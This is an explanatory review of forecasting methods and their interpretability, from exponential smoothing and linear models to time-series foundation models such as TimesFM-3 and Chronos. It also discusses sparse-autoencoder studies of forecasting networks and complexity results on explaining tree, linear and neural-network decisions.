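change = 0.5 × last month's change + 0.3 × last month's error + new error

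An error is the gap between the actual change and the one the model predicted. The errors depend on earlier changes, so the parameters no longer show directly how the past affects the forecast. The weights on past changes don't appear in the formula, but anyone who knows the algebra can derive them. The latest change has a weight of 0.8, the one before it −0.24, and the one before that 0.072. If sales rose by 10 last month, the model adds 8 to its forecast of the next change, but the same rise a month earlier subtracts 2.4.

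### Averages, trees and shared networks

Forecasters often average the predictions of several models. If three models predict 100, 106 and 118, the mean is 108 and the median is 106. *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mean helps when the models' errors differ and partly cancel, but cannot remove a bias that they share. The median limits the damage from one bad model. Even if each of the three forecasts has a clear explanation, there may be no single explanation for 108. For example, if the first model assumes that a trend has ended and the third assumes that it will continue, the average matches neither assumption.

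*Boosted trees* are a long sequence of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the ones before. Somebody has to turn the time series into input variables for them. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) describes a typical set for hourly data with a daily cycle: the last 48 values, the average and spread over the last 12, 24 and 48 hours, the hour of the day and the day of the week. These 56 input variables overlap. For example, the value from 24 hours ago is an input itself and also affects two of the averages and two of the measures of spread.

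These trees forecast one hour at a time and use each forecast as an input for the next. A forecast for this time tomorrow therefore depends on 23 earlier forecasts as well as on real data. An analyst can trace one path through all the trees, but can no longer tell directly how much one past value affects the forecast.

The next step is to train one neural network on many series at once, such as the sales of every product in a chain of shops. Jiang and colleagues note that this lets the network use patterns that the series share. But the network's parameters no longer describe individual series. The bakery's 0.3 describes how quickly bread sales change, while a weight in the shared network is fitted to the sales of thousands of products.

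### A linear model with 32,256 weights

Even a model with no trees or hidden layers can become too big for a person to survey. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed a forecaster with a single linear layer. Each future value is a weighted sum of past values, with separate weights for every step ahead. Forecasting 96 steps from the previous 336 takes 96 × 336 = 32,256 weights. Their *DLinear* model splits the series into a moving average and a remainder, then applies one such layer to each, which doubles the number of weights.

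Every weight has a plain meaning, such as the amount that each extra unit of demand 200 hours ago adds to the forecast for five hours ahead. There are no interactions, so the contributions add up exactly. But reading the weights at one per second would take nine hours, and a single weight can be misleading. If two neighbouring hours nearly always have the same demand, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give almost the same forecasts as weights of 5 and −4. A heat map of all the weights is more useful, since a daily cycle in hourly data appears as stripes 24 hours apart.

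*FITS*, which Xu, Zeng and Xu (2023), in *FITS*, introduced, needs far fewer numbers. It works as follows:

1. It breaks the recent past into waves of different frequencies and discards the fastest ones, which are mostly noise.
2. It stores each wave as a complex number, which records both the wave's height and its timing. Multiplying by another complex number rescales the wave and shifts it in time. For a daily cycle, a shift of six hours is a quarter turn.
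3. One layer of complex weights turns these waves into those of a longer series, which includes the forecast.

With 96 past steps and 720 future ones, DLinear has about 140,000 parameters, while FITS has between 4,500 and 16,000, depending on how many waves it keeps. After subtracting the average of the past values, FITS also computes a weighted sum of them. It is therefore the same kind of model with fewer parameters, but a reader has to interpret those parameters in terms of waves to understand it.

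### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a large network that has already trained on many series and forecasts new ones without retraining. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) studied one such model, TimesFM-3, in *Foundation or Formula?*. Google released the model in August 2026. It has 330,710,976 parameters and trained on over a trillion data points, including Wikipedia page views, Google searches and artificial series. It splits past values into patches of 32, passes them through 20 transformer layers, and returns nine estimates for each future step, ranging from low to high.

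A user gives the model the bakery's sales without fitting any parameters to them, so there is no smoothing constant or slope to look up afterwards. The model uses the same parameters to forecast bread, electricity and interest rates.

The difference shows most clearly when a forecast goes wrong. Ebrahim and colleagues used an exponential smoothing process to generate artificial monthly series with a trend and a yearly cycle, then gave an automatic exponential smoothing program two years of each. That should have given the program an advantage, but its error was 2.7 times that of repeating last year's values. The researchers checked which form of the model the program had chosen and found that it had left out the seasonal pattern for every series, because two years was too little data to fit one.

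In another test, the program did much worse than a second program that used the same method. The researchers traced the difference to one number, a seasonal smoothing constant that the first program had set close to zero.

TimesFM-3 did badly on series that had grown and then levelled off near 200. Its average forecast fell to 128 after 48 steps, and two other foundation models also predicted a decline. The researchers could not establish why, and they write that when TimesFM-3 forecasts badly "there is nothing to inspect". That is too strong, because the model's weights are public, but an ordinary analyst has no practical way to interpret 330 million of them.

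### What a good record leaves open

Past outcomes show how accurate a model has been, but not what its accuracy depends on. Suppose ice cream sales peak every July. A model that uses school holidays and one that uses temperature could forecast sales equally well until a heatwave in May.

Zeng and colleagues put the past values in random order before giving them to several trained models. On daily exchange rates, the linear model's error rose by 27% on average, while the error of three transformers hardly changed. Those transformers had evidently made almost no use of the order of the values, which nobody could have known from their error scores alone.

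The world also changes after training. With exponential smoothing, the bakery knows how quickly its forecasts will adapt, whereas users of a large network usually find out only by watching its forecasts. When Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 on economic data from 2025 and 2026, its forecasts continued the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates far beyond what happened.

People often change a forecast before they use it. In 2009 Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues published an analysis of over 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, but small ones often made it worse, and upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones.

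Opaque forecasts are harder to adjust sensibly. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 1,000, and a manager expects a promotion to add 200. If the forecast comes from exponential smoothing of past sales, the manager knows it doesn't account for the promotion and can raise it to 1,200. If it comes from a network that has information about promotions, the forecast may already include an extra 150 for this one, so adding 200 would count most of the effect twice.

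### Two kinds of weather model

The parts of a complex model can still have a meaning. A traditional weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and stores the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in each. It uses the laws of physics to calculate how these change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. For anything smaller than a cell, such as individual clouds, it uses approximate formulas with adjustable constants.

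Nobody can follow a whole run of a weather model, and patches in the code can obscure the method, as Creel found with climate models. But if the model predicts too much rain, meteorologists can check whether it brought in too much moist air or whether its cloud formula turned too much of the moisture into rain.

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind described in 2023, is a neural network with 36.7 million parameters. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this step until it has made the 40 predictions in a ten-day forecast. It was more accurate than the leading European physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one machine. Since February 2025, the European forecasting centre has run its own learned model alongside its physical one.

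GraphCast is easier to check than most networks of its size because every six-hour step produces a weather map that meteorologists can read. The computation between two maps is opaque. A map can show that a storm turned north, and a physical model's equations can show which forces turned it, but GraphCast has no separate part for any of those forces.

Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a learned model has picked up the physics. Selz and Craig (2023) made tiny changes to the starting conditions of Pangu-Weather, another learned model. In the real atmosphere, such differences grow very quickly at first (the butterfly effect), but in Pangu-Weather they did not. Someone who trusted the model on this would conclude that weather is predictable much further ahead than it is. Learned models still depend on physical ones, because they train on historical records that combine observations with a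 physical simulation.

### The evidence up to 2023

For a long time, the evidence suggested that complexity did little to improve forecasts. In 2015 Green and Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that compared simple methods with complex ones. They called a method simple if its users could understand it, so their review bears directly on opacity. None of the papers showed on balance that complexity improved accuracy, and in the 25 with usable figures it raised the error by 27% on average. Both men had long argued for simple methods, and the review came before most of the networks described here.

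The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis organises, give a more neutral test because contestants submit forecasts without knowing the outcomes. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 time series. The winning entry combined exponential smoothing for each series with a neural network trained across many of them, and had nearly 10% less error than a simple average of the forecasts from three smoothing methods. None of the six entries that relied on machine learning alone beat that average.

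The 2020 M5 competition used 42,840 related series of Walmart sales, along with data on prices and special days. The winner averaged several boosted-tree models and beat the best simple benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing, by 22%. Complex models could learn more from this data because products shared patterns and the extra information helped with prediction. Even so, over 90% of the 5,507 teams failed to beat exponential smoothing.

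Zeng and colleagues published their linear models when transformers were becoming popular for forecasting far ahead. On nine data sets, the linear models' squared error was mostly 20 to 50% lower than that of the best of five transformers. The researchers suspected that transformers had looked good in earlier studies because they predicted all the steps at once, as the linear models also did, while the rival methods forecast one step at a time, which lets errors build up.

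The comparison was not entirely even. The linear models saw 336 past steps and the transformers only 96, because each type did best with about that much. Zeng and colleagues also report some results for a linear model with 96 steps, which allow a fairer comparison with FEDformer, the strongest transformer. These are the squared errors for forecasts 96 steps ahead:

| Data | Linear, 336 steps | Linear, 96 steps | FEDformer, 96 steps |
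|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.082 | 0.084 | 0.148 |
| Hourly readings from electrical equipment | 0.375 | 0.400 | 0.376 |

With equal histories, FEDformer was slightly better than the linear model on the equipment data, so part of the linear models' advantage was that they could use a longer history. The linear model was still much better on exchange rates, but repeating the last value scored 0.081, so that result reflects the transformer's weakness more than the linear model's skill.

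PatchTST, a 2023 transformer that processes the series in patches, was a stronger competing model. For forecasts 720 steps ahead on the same equipment data, Xu and colleagues measured a squared error of 0.456 for PatchTST and 0.424 for the tiny FITS. On another data set, FITS was slightly less accurate than the best competing model at three of four forecast lengths.

Linear models learn regular cycles well, but *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that they struggle when signals do not repeat or when several series have different periods. Garcia and Remy (2026), in *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting*, tested models on artificial data with a known pattern. A linear method recovered a linear pattern almost perfectly, and a transformer did worse. But only the transformer recovered a pattern in which the effect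 of one variable depended on whether another was positive or negative.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* that a simplified form of attention cannot beat a linear predictor when each value in a series is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise. Real series may not follow that pattern.

### Foundation models and simple baselines in 2026

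Foundation models now outperform simple methods on standard benchmarks. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares models on GIFT-Eval, a collection of 97 forecasting tasks. All three foundation models it lists had lower overall error than every statistical method and every network trained for the task. *t0* (2026), a developer's report on a new foundation model, also states that the best foundation models beat tuned specialised models on public benchmarks.

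Foundation models may do better on public data than on new data, though, because they may have already trained on it. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 401 data sets used to test these models, which found that only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data.

One solution is to forecast events that have not happened yet. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with 17 continuously updated data sets, including temperatures, the number of share bikes available and cryptocurrency prices. It reports that foundation models still forecast well, but rank very differently than on older benchmarks.

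Ebrahim and colleagues chose another solution and generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes, then added tests on real data. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, compared six foundation models with simple methods on real data, some of it recently collected. Together, the two studies show how much the result depends on the data:

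| Data | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, seasonal, two years of history | TimesFM-3's error 42% below automatic ARIMA's, but repeating last year's values was better still | Ebrahim and colleagues |
| Artificial, seasonal, four years or more | ARIMA's error 21–24% below TimesFM-3's | Ebrahim and colleagues |
| Artificial, with a sudden jump in level | TimesFM-3 slightly better | Ebrahim and colleagues |
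| 101 US economic series, 2025–26 | No significant difference from ARIMA | Ebrahim and colleagues |
| Polish electricity demand, 12 hours ahead | Best foundation models wrong by 4%, ARIMA by 14% | Michael and colleagues |
| US share index fund, one day ahead | Both wrong by about 0.8% | Michael and colleagues |
| US share index fund, one year ahead | Best foundation model wrong by 8.3%, ARIMA and a random walk by 9.7% | Michael and colleagues |

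The gap for Polish electricity is the largest in the table, but Michael and colleagues did not include the obvious simple baseline, which repeats the value from the same hour of the previous day. Their ARIMA model also had a fixed form, while Ebrahim and colleagues let the software choose the form for each series.

Short-term prices remain hard for every model to predict. In *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, Andreoletti (2026) trained PatchTST to predict the euro-dollar exchange rate. Its squared error was 1.71 times that of a one-parameter rule that multiplies the last price by a constant. The rule did better in 92% of the test periods, mainly because PatchTST had learned from noise.

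Which model is most accurate sometimes depends on how researchers measure error. Ebrahim and colleagues tested forecasts of demand that is zero most of the time, as with spare parts. By average absolute error, TimesFM-3 easily beat ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Forecasting zero for every period scored even better, although a warehouse that followed that forecast would never stock anything. By squared error, methods designed for such data beat TimesFM-3's standard forecast.

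The best case for TimesFM-3 is its consistency. Across 36 combinations of process and length, its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every traditional method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one combination. This consistency is valuable to a company with thousands of different series and no time to examine each one.

This advantage disappeared beyond about two years of monthly forecasts, where ARIMA had the better worst case. It also shrank to almost nothing when the software had to work out whether the data was seasonal, because repeating last year's values was then no longer available as a benchmark. The four other foundation models did not have this advantage, so users cannot assume that one such model will behave like another.

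The M4 data allows a comparison over time. Ebrahim and colleagues scored old and new methods on 1,000 of its monthly series, where 1 is the error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value after adjusting for the season:

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Best M4 entry on these series (2018) | 0.831 |
| M4 winner (2018) | 0.848 |
| TimesFM-3 (2026) | 0.862 |
| Average of three traditional methods | 0.868 |
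| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |

TimesFM-3 came close to the best entries of 2018 without any fitting, but it beat a plain average of traditional methods by less than 1%.

Users also need to know how far to trust a forecast, so most models give a range. An 80% range should contain the outcome four times out of five. In tests by Michael and colleagues, an earlier version of TimesFM predicted traffic half an hour ahead at a road junction, and its 80% ranges contained only about 7% of the outcomes. The ranges from two other foundation models, Chronos-2 and TiRex, contained close to 80%.

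Traditional ranges can also fail, but they follow from stated assumptions, such as that errors have a bell-shaped distribution, which an analyst can test before relying on the range. A foundation model learns its ranges from data, and most users can check them only by comparing them with outcomes.

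## What has been found inside forecasting networks?

Researchers can study forecasting networks with the same tools they use on language models. Two studies from 2026 used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a dictionary. In a small transformer, a dictionary with half as many features as the layer had units worked nearly as well as a much larger one. In a large foundation model, removing a single feature sometimes ruined the forecasts.

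### A one-layer PatchTST

In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) trained small versions of PatchTST on eight standard benchmarks, including electricity use, road traffic and exchange rates. Each network had one transformer layer, with attention followed by a block of 32 to 256 ordinary units. With four forecast lengths per benchmark, there were 32 tests.

For each network, Yıldırım trained autoencoders with half as many features as the block had units, the same number, and four times as many. Yıldırım then replaced the block's real activity with each autoencoder's reconstruction during forecasting. The effect on forecast error differed by only 0.214 percentage points on average between the smallest and largest autoencoders. If a block of 32 units stored 100 useful features in overlapping directions, forecasts should improve much more when the autoencoder grows from 16 features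 to 128, because the smaller one would have to leave most of the useful features out.

This result is weak evidence where the block has little effect on the forecast. On the four ETT benchmarks, which contain readings from electrical equipment, setting the whole block to zero raised the error by at most 8.3%. The electricity data gives a stronger test. For forecasts 96 steps ahead, zeroing the block raised the error by 131%, while using the smallest dictionary raised it by 3.3% and the largest by 2.9%. The small dictionary therefore kept nearly all the information the forecast depended on, which is good evidence against strong superposition in that block.

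Even there, the block may be doing less than the 131% suggests. For electricity forecasts 720 steps ahead, the smallest dictionary averaged only 0.6 active features at a time, yet the error rose by 2%, compared with 25% when the block was zeroed. Much of the block's contribution may be a constant that does not depend on the input.

Yıldırım also made the ten most active features five times as strong. The forecasts moved by an average of 0.031 standard deviations of the series. For the shortest forecasts on one ETT data set, the shift was 0.022 and the typical forecast error was about 0.4.

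Yıldırım also reports that up to 66% of the features in the biggest dictionaries never activated on the traffic data. On the other benchmarks, the figure was 7% or less.

The block is also the widest part of the network, with twice as many numbers as the list passed between parts. Yıldırım considers the absence of superposition there informative because features should be easiest to separate in a wide space. But a wide space also has the most room for features without overlap, so superposition could still exist in the narrower parts.

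Yıldırım argues that linear models such as DLinear succeed because these benchmarks do not require rich combinations of features. The results of the one-layer networks support this on weather and electricity, where they matched the published three-layer PatchTST, but their squared error was up to 16% higher on one of the ETT data sets. A network without superposition is not necessarily linear, because it could give every feature its own unit and still combine the features nonlinearly. Removing the nonlinear block had little effect on the ETT data, which is more direct evidence that a linear model loses little there, although attention is also nonlinear.

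### Removing features from Chronos

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) studied Chronos-T5-Large, a foundation model with 710 million parameters. The model rescales each past value and assigns it to one of 4,096 bins, so a series becomes a sequence of tokens, as in a language model. An encoder with 24 blocks processes the past values, and a decoder with another 24 blocks generates possible futures one value at a time.

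Because the model produces several possible futures, Mishra measured error with the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. For a set of sampled outcomes, it is

CRPS = average distance from the samples to the real outcome − ½ × average distance between two samples

Suppose a model's four samples for a bakery's sales are 90, 100, 110 and 120 loaves, and the bakery sells 104. The samples' average distance from 104 is 10. The average distance between two samples, including each sample paired with itself, is 12.5. Subtracting half of this from 10 gives a CRPS of 3.75 loaves. Lower is better. If all the samples are the same, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so four samples of 110 would score 6.

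Mishra trained autoencoders with 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active at once, at six points in the model. The removal experiments covered three points in the encoder. Each one set a feature to zero, rebuilt the model's activity from the remaining features, and let the model finish its forecast of ETT data. All 392 of these removals raised the CRPS. Mishra also removed features cumulatively, which gave the last column of this table:

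| Part of encoder | Features tested | Median rise from removing one | Largest rise from removing one | CRPS at start and end of joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (block 5) | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| Middle (block 11) | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| Final (block 23) | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| Final, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

In the third row, removing 64 features together improved the forecasts. Chance is a simpler explanation than Mishra's suggestion that some features in the final block help with other kinds of data but hurt on ETT. The improvement appeared in a run with 256 stretches of data and four samples per forecast, but vanished in a larger run with 1,024 stretches and eight samples.

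In the larger run, removing any one of 200 features raised the CRPS by almost exactly the same amount, about 2.37, yet removing them all together made no difference. This could be because the increase came from inserting the autoencoder, whose reconstruction is imperfect even with every feature in place. Mishra compared each removal with the untouched model, so this error would make every feature look important. A fairer comparison would be with the model running on the complete reconstruction.

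The same problem might explain why the starting values in the last column range from 2.61 to 7.05 even though the model and data were the same. Mishra's list of checkpoints for the joint removals begins with one feature removed, not zero, so the starting values may already include the effect of inserting a particular autoencoder and removing its first feature.

It is therefore doubtful that all 392 features matter. There is better evidence that some early and middle features do, because the largest rises were about 30 times the median, and a fixed rise from insertion cannot explain that. Removing features together in those blocks also made forecasts much worse. The ranking of individual features is less certain, since Mishra repeated the experiment with more data only for the final block.

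### The unlabelled features

Mishra labelled features by comparing their activity with known properties of artificial series, such as a rising trend or a sudden jump in level. Only 17.2% of the 49,152 features received a label. The middle block had 1,024 features for upward jumps and only 45 for seasonal patterns, while the final block had 1,439 for seasonal patterns.

Mishra concludes from this and the removal results that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising repeated patterns. However, Mishra chose which features to remove by the size of their decoder weights and does not give their labels, so the features whose removal did the most damage may have had nothing to do with abrupt changes.

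Many unlabelled features may have been inactive. In the early block, 4.9% of features had labels and 4.8% were active. These shares were 25.8% and 23.3% in the middle block, and 59.8% and 54.0% in the final block. The three blocks had roughly 390, 1,900 and 4,400 active features respectively, in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The middle and final blocks therefore had more active features than dimensions, which is consistent with superposition but only weak evidence for it, because a dictionary can split one real feature into several.

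### Are the middle layers important or redundant?

Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict Mishra in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*. They switched off whole layers in five foundation models, including Chronos, and found that losing the middle layers harmed the forecasts least. When they removed 28% of the attention heads and two blocks of ordinary units from TimesFM 2.5, the error rose by only about 6%. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) also reports groups of layers with largely redundant representations.

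The two kinds of ablation remove different things. Every layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Suppose one number in the list is 10 after the first ten layers, and the next layer adds 0.1. Switching off that layer leaves 10, while zeroing the number itself destroys what all the earlier layers contributed. Bao and colleagues did the former and Mishra did something closer to the latter. A middle layer can therefore add little even when the information passing through it is essential. (The data also differed, since the Chronos tests by Bao and colleagues used artificial chaotic systems.)

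Foundation models often copy a stretch of the past into the forecast, and Bao and colleagues also traced this behaviour to particular attention heads. In Chronos, heads that concentrate on a few past moments appear to do the copying, and removing just one of them could stop it. These heads resemble the induction heads of language models. Copying could also help explain good forecasts of seasonal data, for which repeating last year's values is often a strong baseline.

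### Comparing the PatchTST and Chronos results

The PatchTST and Chronos studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Yıldırım | Mishra |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One-layer PatchTST | Chronos-T5-Large, 48 blocks |
| Training data | One benchmark per network | Many series from different fields |
| Test data | Eight benchmarks, including ETT | ETT |
| Part examined | Block of 32–256 units | Mainly the residual stream, 1,024 numbers |
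| Dictionary | 0.5 to 4 times the width | 8 times the width |
| Features active at once | About 1–10 in the largest dictionary | 64 |
| Change to features | Made five times as strong | Set to zero |
| Measure | Movement of the forecast | Rise in CRPS |

Yıldırım looked for signs of superposition, while Mishra looked for features that affect forecasts. Both could be right, because a feature can affect forecasts without overlapping with other features.

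Both studies used ETT, so the test data alone cannot explain the difference. Chronos is far larger and was trained on far more varied series, so the evidence cannot separate the effect of model size from that of training data. Varying the dictionary size in Chronos models of several sizes, all trained on the same data, would show whether model size matters.

*TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) provides better evidence that the method matters. It also applied autoencoders to PatchTST on ETT data, but used dictionaries of 2,048 features with roughly 200 to 300 active at a time. Some features followed the slope of the series or how much it fluctuated. Deleting selected features moved the forecasts 1.1 to 3 times as much as deleting other features that were active about as often. These were chosen examples, with 12 samples each, and the ratios do not show whether the movements were large. But the results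 show that a different autoencoder can find features with distinguishable effects in the same type of model.

Liu and Xie also ran their autoencoders on DLinear, a linear model, and again found over 200 features active at a time. Having many active features therefore does not prove that a network is computing anything complicated. Liu and Xie chose their settings to aim for about 256 active features, so the number reflects their choice as much as the model.

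### Readable properties that barely affect the forecast

In *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026) found features in the foundation model Chronos-2 that match coherent patterns over time, and they describe the work as an initial step. Such matches need to be compared with results from an untrained network, because autoencoders can also find interpretable features in language models with random weights.

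Two separate methods share the name TimeSAE. One *TimeSAE*, a study of the foundation model MOMENT-1-large, reports that strengthening particular features shifts forecasts in predictable ways. Its autoencoder accounts for 79% of the variance in the model's activity. The other, by Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), learns concepts from the input series and checks that the forecaster produces the same outputs when given series rebuilt from those concepts. It explains the forecaster's behaviour post hoc, without examining its internal activity, so it cannot show whether the network uses superposition.

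A property can be easy to read from a network's activity and still have little influence on its forecasts. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, tested this in nine foundation models. They generated pairs of artificial histories that differed in one property, such as the slope of a trend, but had the same random noise. They then compared how the forecast changed with how it should have changed.

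In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, a simple linear readout recovered the property almost as well as a reference calculation that was given the type of process. But the median response of the forecasts was only 0.46, compared with 1 for an ideal forecast. With a response of 0.46, a steeper trend that should add 10 units to the rise over the forecast period would add only 4.6. In three models, forecasts moved in the wrong direction when the slope changed.

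Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, found a similar gap in Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems. While Toto processed calm series, they blended in its internal activity from series that were about to show sudden bursts. A linear readout of the model's activity then predicted more bursts, as intended. But in less than half of cases, the forecasts themselves were burstier than when the blended activity came from a randomly chosen series.

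A feature's label therefore cannot explain a forecast by itself. Strengthening the feature by hand also does not show whether the forecast normally depends on it. When Yang and colleagues edited the models' internal activity directly, the later layers could produce the correct change in the forecast. But changing the input often moved that activity in a different direction, so the later layers did not receive the activity they needed to respond correctly.

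## Are there mathematical limits to explaining a complex model?

Theorems can apply to every possible method of explaining a model, including ones nobody has invented, while experiments on networks cannot show whether better methods would make the networks easy to explain. Some theorems concern how much computation it takes to find an explanation, and others concern how short an accurate explanation can be.

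### Questions about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. They studied models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. Suppose a bank uses this small decision tree:

- If the applicant has a job, approve the loan if they have savings. If they have no savings, approve it only if they have a guarantor.
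- If the applicant has no job, approve the loan only if they have savings.

One applicant has a job, savings and a guarantor, so the bank approves the loan. There are several ways to explain this:

- The *smallest change* is the fewest inputs that would have to change to reverse the decision. Here it is two. Losing any one of the three makes no difference, but losing both the savings and the guarantor leads to a refusal.
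- A *sufficient reason* is a set of the applicant's answers that guarantees the decision, whatever the other answers are. "Has a job and a guarantor" is one.
- The *smallest sufficient reason* is "has savings". The applicant's path through the tree involves two answers, job and savings, so reading the path does not always give the shortest reason.
- *Counting completions* means counting how many ways of filling in unknown answers lead to approval. If the bank knows only that someone has a job, three of the four combinations of savings and guarantor do. If all four are equally likely, the chance of approval is 75%.

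A computer can find the smallest change in a much bigger tree by going through the end points that give the opposite decision and counting how many answers on the path to each one differ from the applicant's. The bank's tree has two end points for refusal, and the path to each differs from the applicant's answers in two places. The computer can also go through the end points in a similar way to count completions or check a proposed reason.

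Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the smallest sufficient reason. A computer could test every set of answers, but 40 answers can form over a trillion sets.

### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard each question is to answer for three types of model. "Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The results for trees also cover diagrams whose branches merge again, as long as no path tests the same feature twice.

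| Question | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this reason sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Running a network once is enough to check whether two proposed changes reverse its decision. But finding such changes is *NP-hard*, which means a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for a wide range of other search problems, including many in scheduling and logic. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. An *NP-complete* problem is an NP-hard problem whose answers are also easy to check.

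For a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample proves that the answer is no, but proving that the answer is yes requires ruling out every counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems, such as finding a network's smallest sufficient reason, are harder still, because a computer has to search through many sets of inputs and even checking one set is hard. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

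Neural networks are hard to explain partly because they can compute any logical formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − *x*) means "not *x*", and ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) means "*x* and *y*". We can therefore turn a logic puzzle with 100 unknowns into a network that outputs yes only for a solution. If we give the network a wrong solution, asking whether some change to it would make the output yes is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

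A linear model cannot do this, and its smallest sufficient reason is easy to find. Suppose another bank approves a loan if 5 × job + 3 × savings + 2 × guarantor is at least 5. For an applicant who has all three, the job alone contributes 5, which is enough for approval, so "has a job" is the smallest reason. With more inputs, a computer adds them to the reason in order of contribution, largest first, until the decision is certain.

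Counting completions is easier for trees, while finding the smallest reason is easier for linear models, which fits Räz's observation that people also understand the two in different ways. The last row of the table makes linear models look more like networks than they are. Barceló and colleagues also proved that a close approximation to the count can always be computed quickly for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not always for networks.

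*Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) found a similar division when looking for the largest change that would leave a decision the same. For example, suppose a company rejects only applicants who want both a part-time job and a high salary. Someone who applied for a full-time job on site at a low salary would still have been hired if they had asked to work remotely for a high salary. Finding the largest such change is fast for trees and linear models but NP-complete for networks.

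### What makes the questions hard?

The results in the table do not depend directly on the number of parameters. Three of the four questions can still be answered quickly for a linear model with a million inputs. The network that doubles its input has a million weights, but questions about its output are trivial to answer once someone knows the rule. The theorems describe the hardest models in a class, so a large model can be easy to explain if its function is simple.

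Deeper networks can be harder to explain, but the ordinary categories do not show this because most of the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues used a finer scale, which measures how the work grows with the network when the number of allowed changes is small. On that scale, finding the smallest change is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. This result assumes that the levels of the scale differ, as most experts believe, and that the weights have few digits. It does not show whether the question is easier with 6 layers than with 12, and it does not make the question easy at either 6 or 36 layers.

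*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) later proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer, so shallow networks can also be hard to explain in this sense.

Interactions between variables seem to matter more. An additive network has a separate small network for each input variable and adds up their outputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) compares additive networks with ones whose parts can each combine several variables. Researchers measure the work by counting calls to a *verifier*, a program that proves whether a network's output can change within a given range of inputs. Without interactions, the number of calls needed to find a smallest sufficient reason grows in proportion to the number of variables. If each part can combine even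 a small, fixed number of variables, the problem becomes as hard as it is for neural networks in general, and the worst case takes exponentially many calls.

The data can also cause difficulty. A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including unrealistic ones. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. A few pixels may guarantee the answer "0" for every image of either digit, but not for a picture of a cat with the same values in those pixels.

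To exclude the cat, researchers need a second model that recognises realistic images, and this may have to be a neural network. Amir and colleagues proved that finding the explanation is then at least as hard as finding one for the second model. The problem can therefore be NP-hard even when the original model is a simple decision tree, because the difficulty comes from describing the data.

### One output or the whole model

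Explaining a whole model sounds harder than explaining one output, but Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found that this is not always so. They looked for the smallest set of input variables whose values settle the output for every possible input, not just one:

| Model | Smallest reason for one output | Smallest set of variables for all outputs |
|---|---|---|
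| Trees | NP-complete | fast |
| Linear models | fast | coNP-complete |
| Neural networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

One output can have a huge number of minimal reasons. Suppose a rule approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions. If a person meets all 20, any ten of them guarantee approval and fewer than ten don't, so the approval has 184,756 minimal reasons. By contrast, Bassan and colleagues proved that only one minimal set of variables works for all outputs. It consists of every variable that ever makes a difference, so a computer can find it by testing the variables one at a time.

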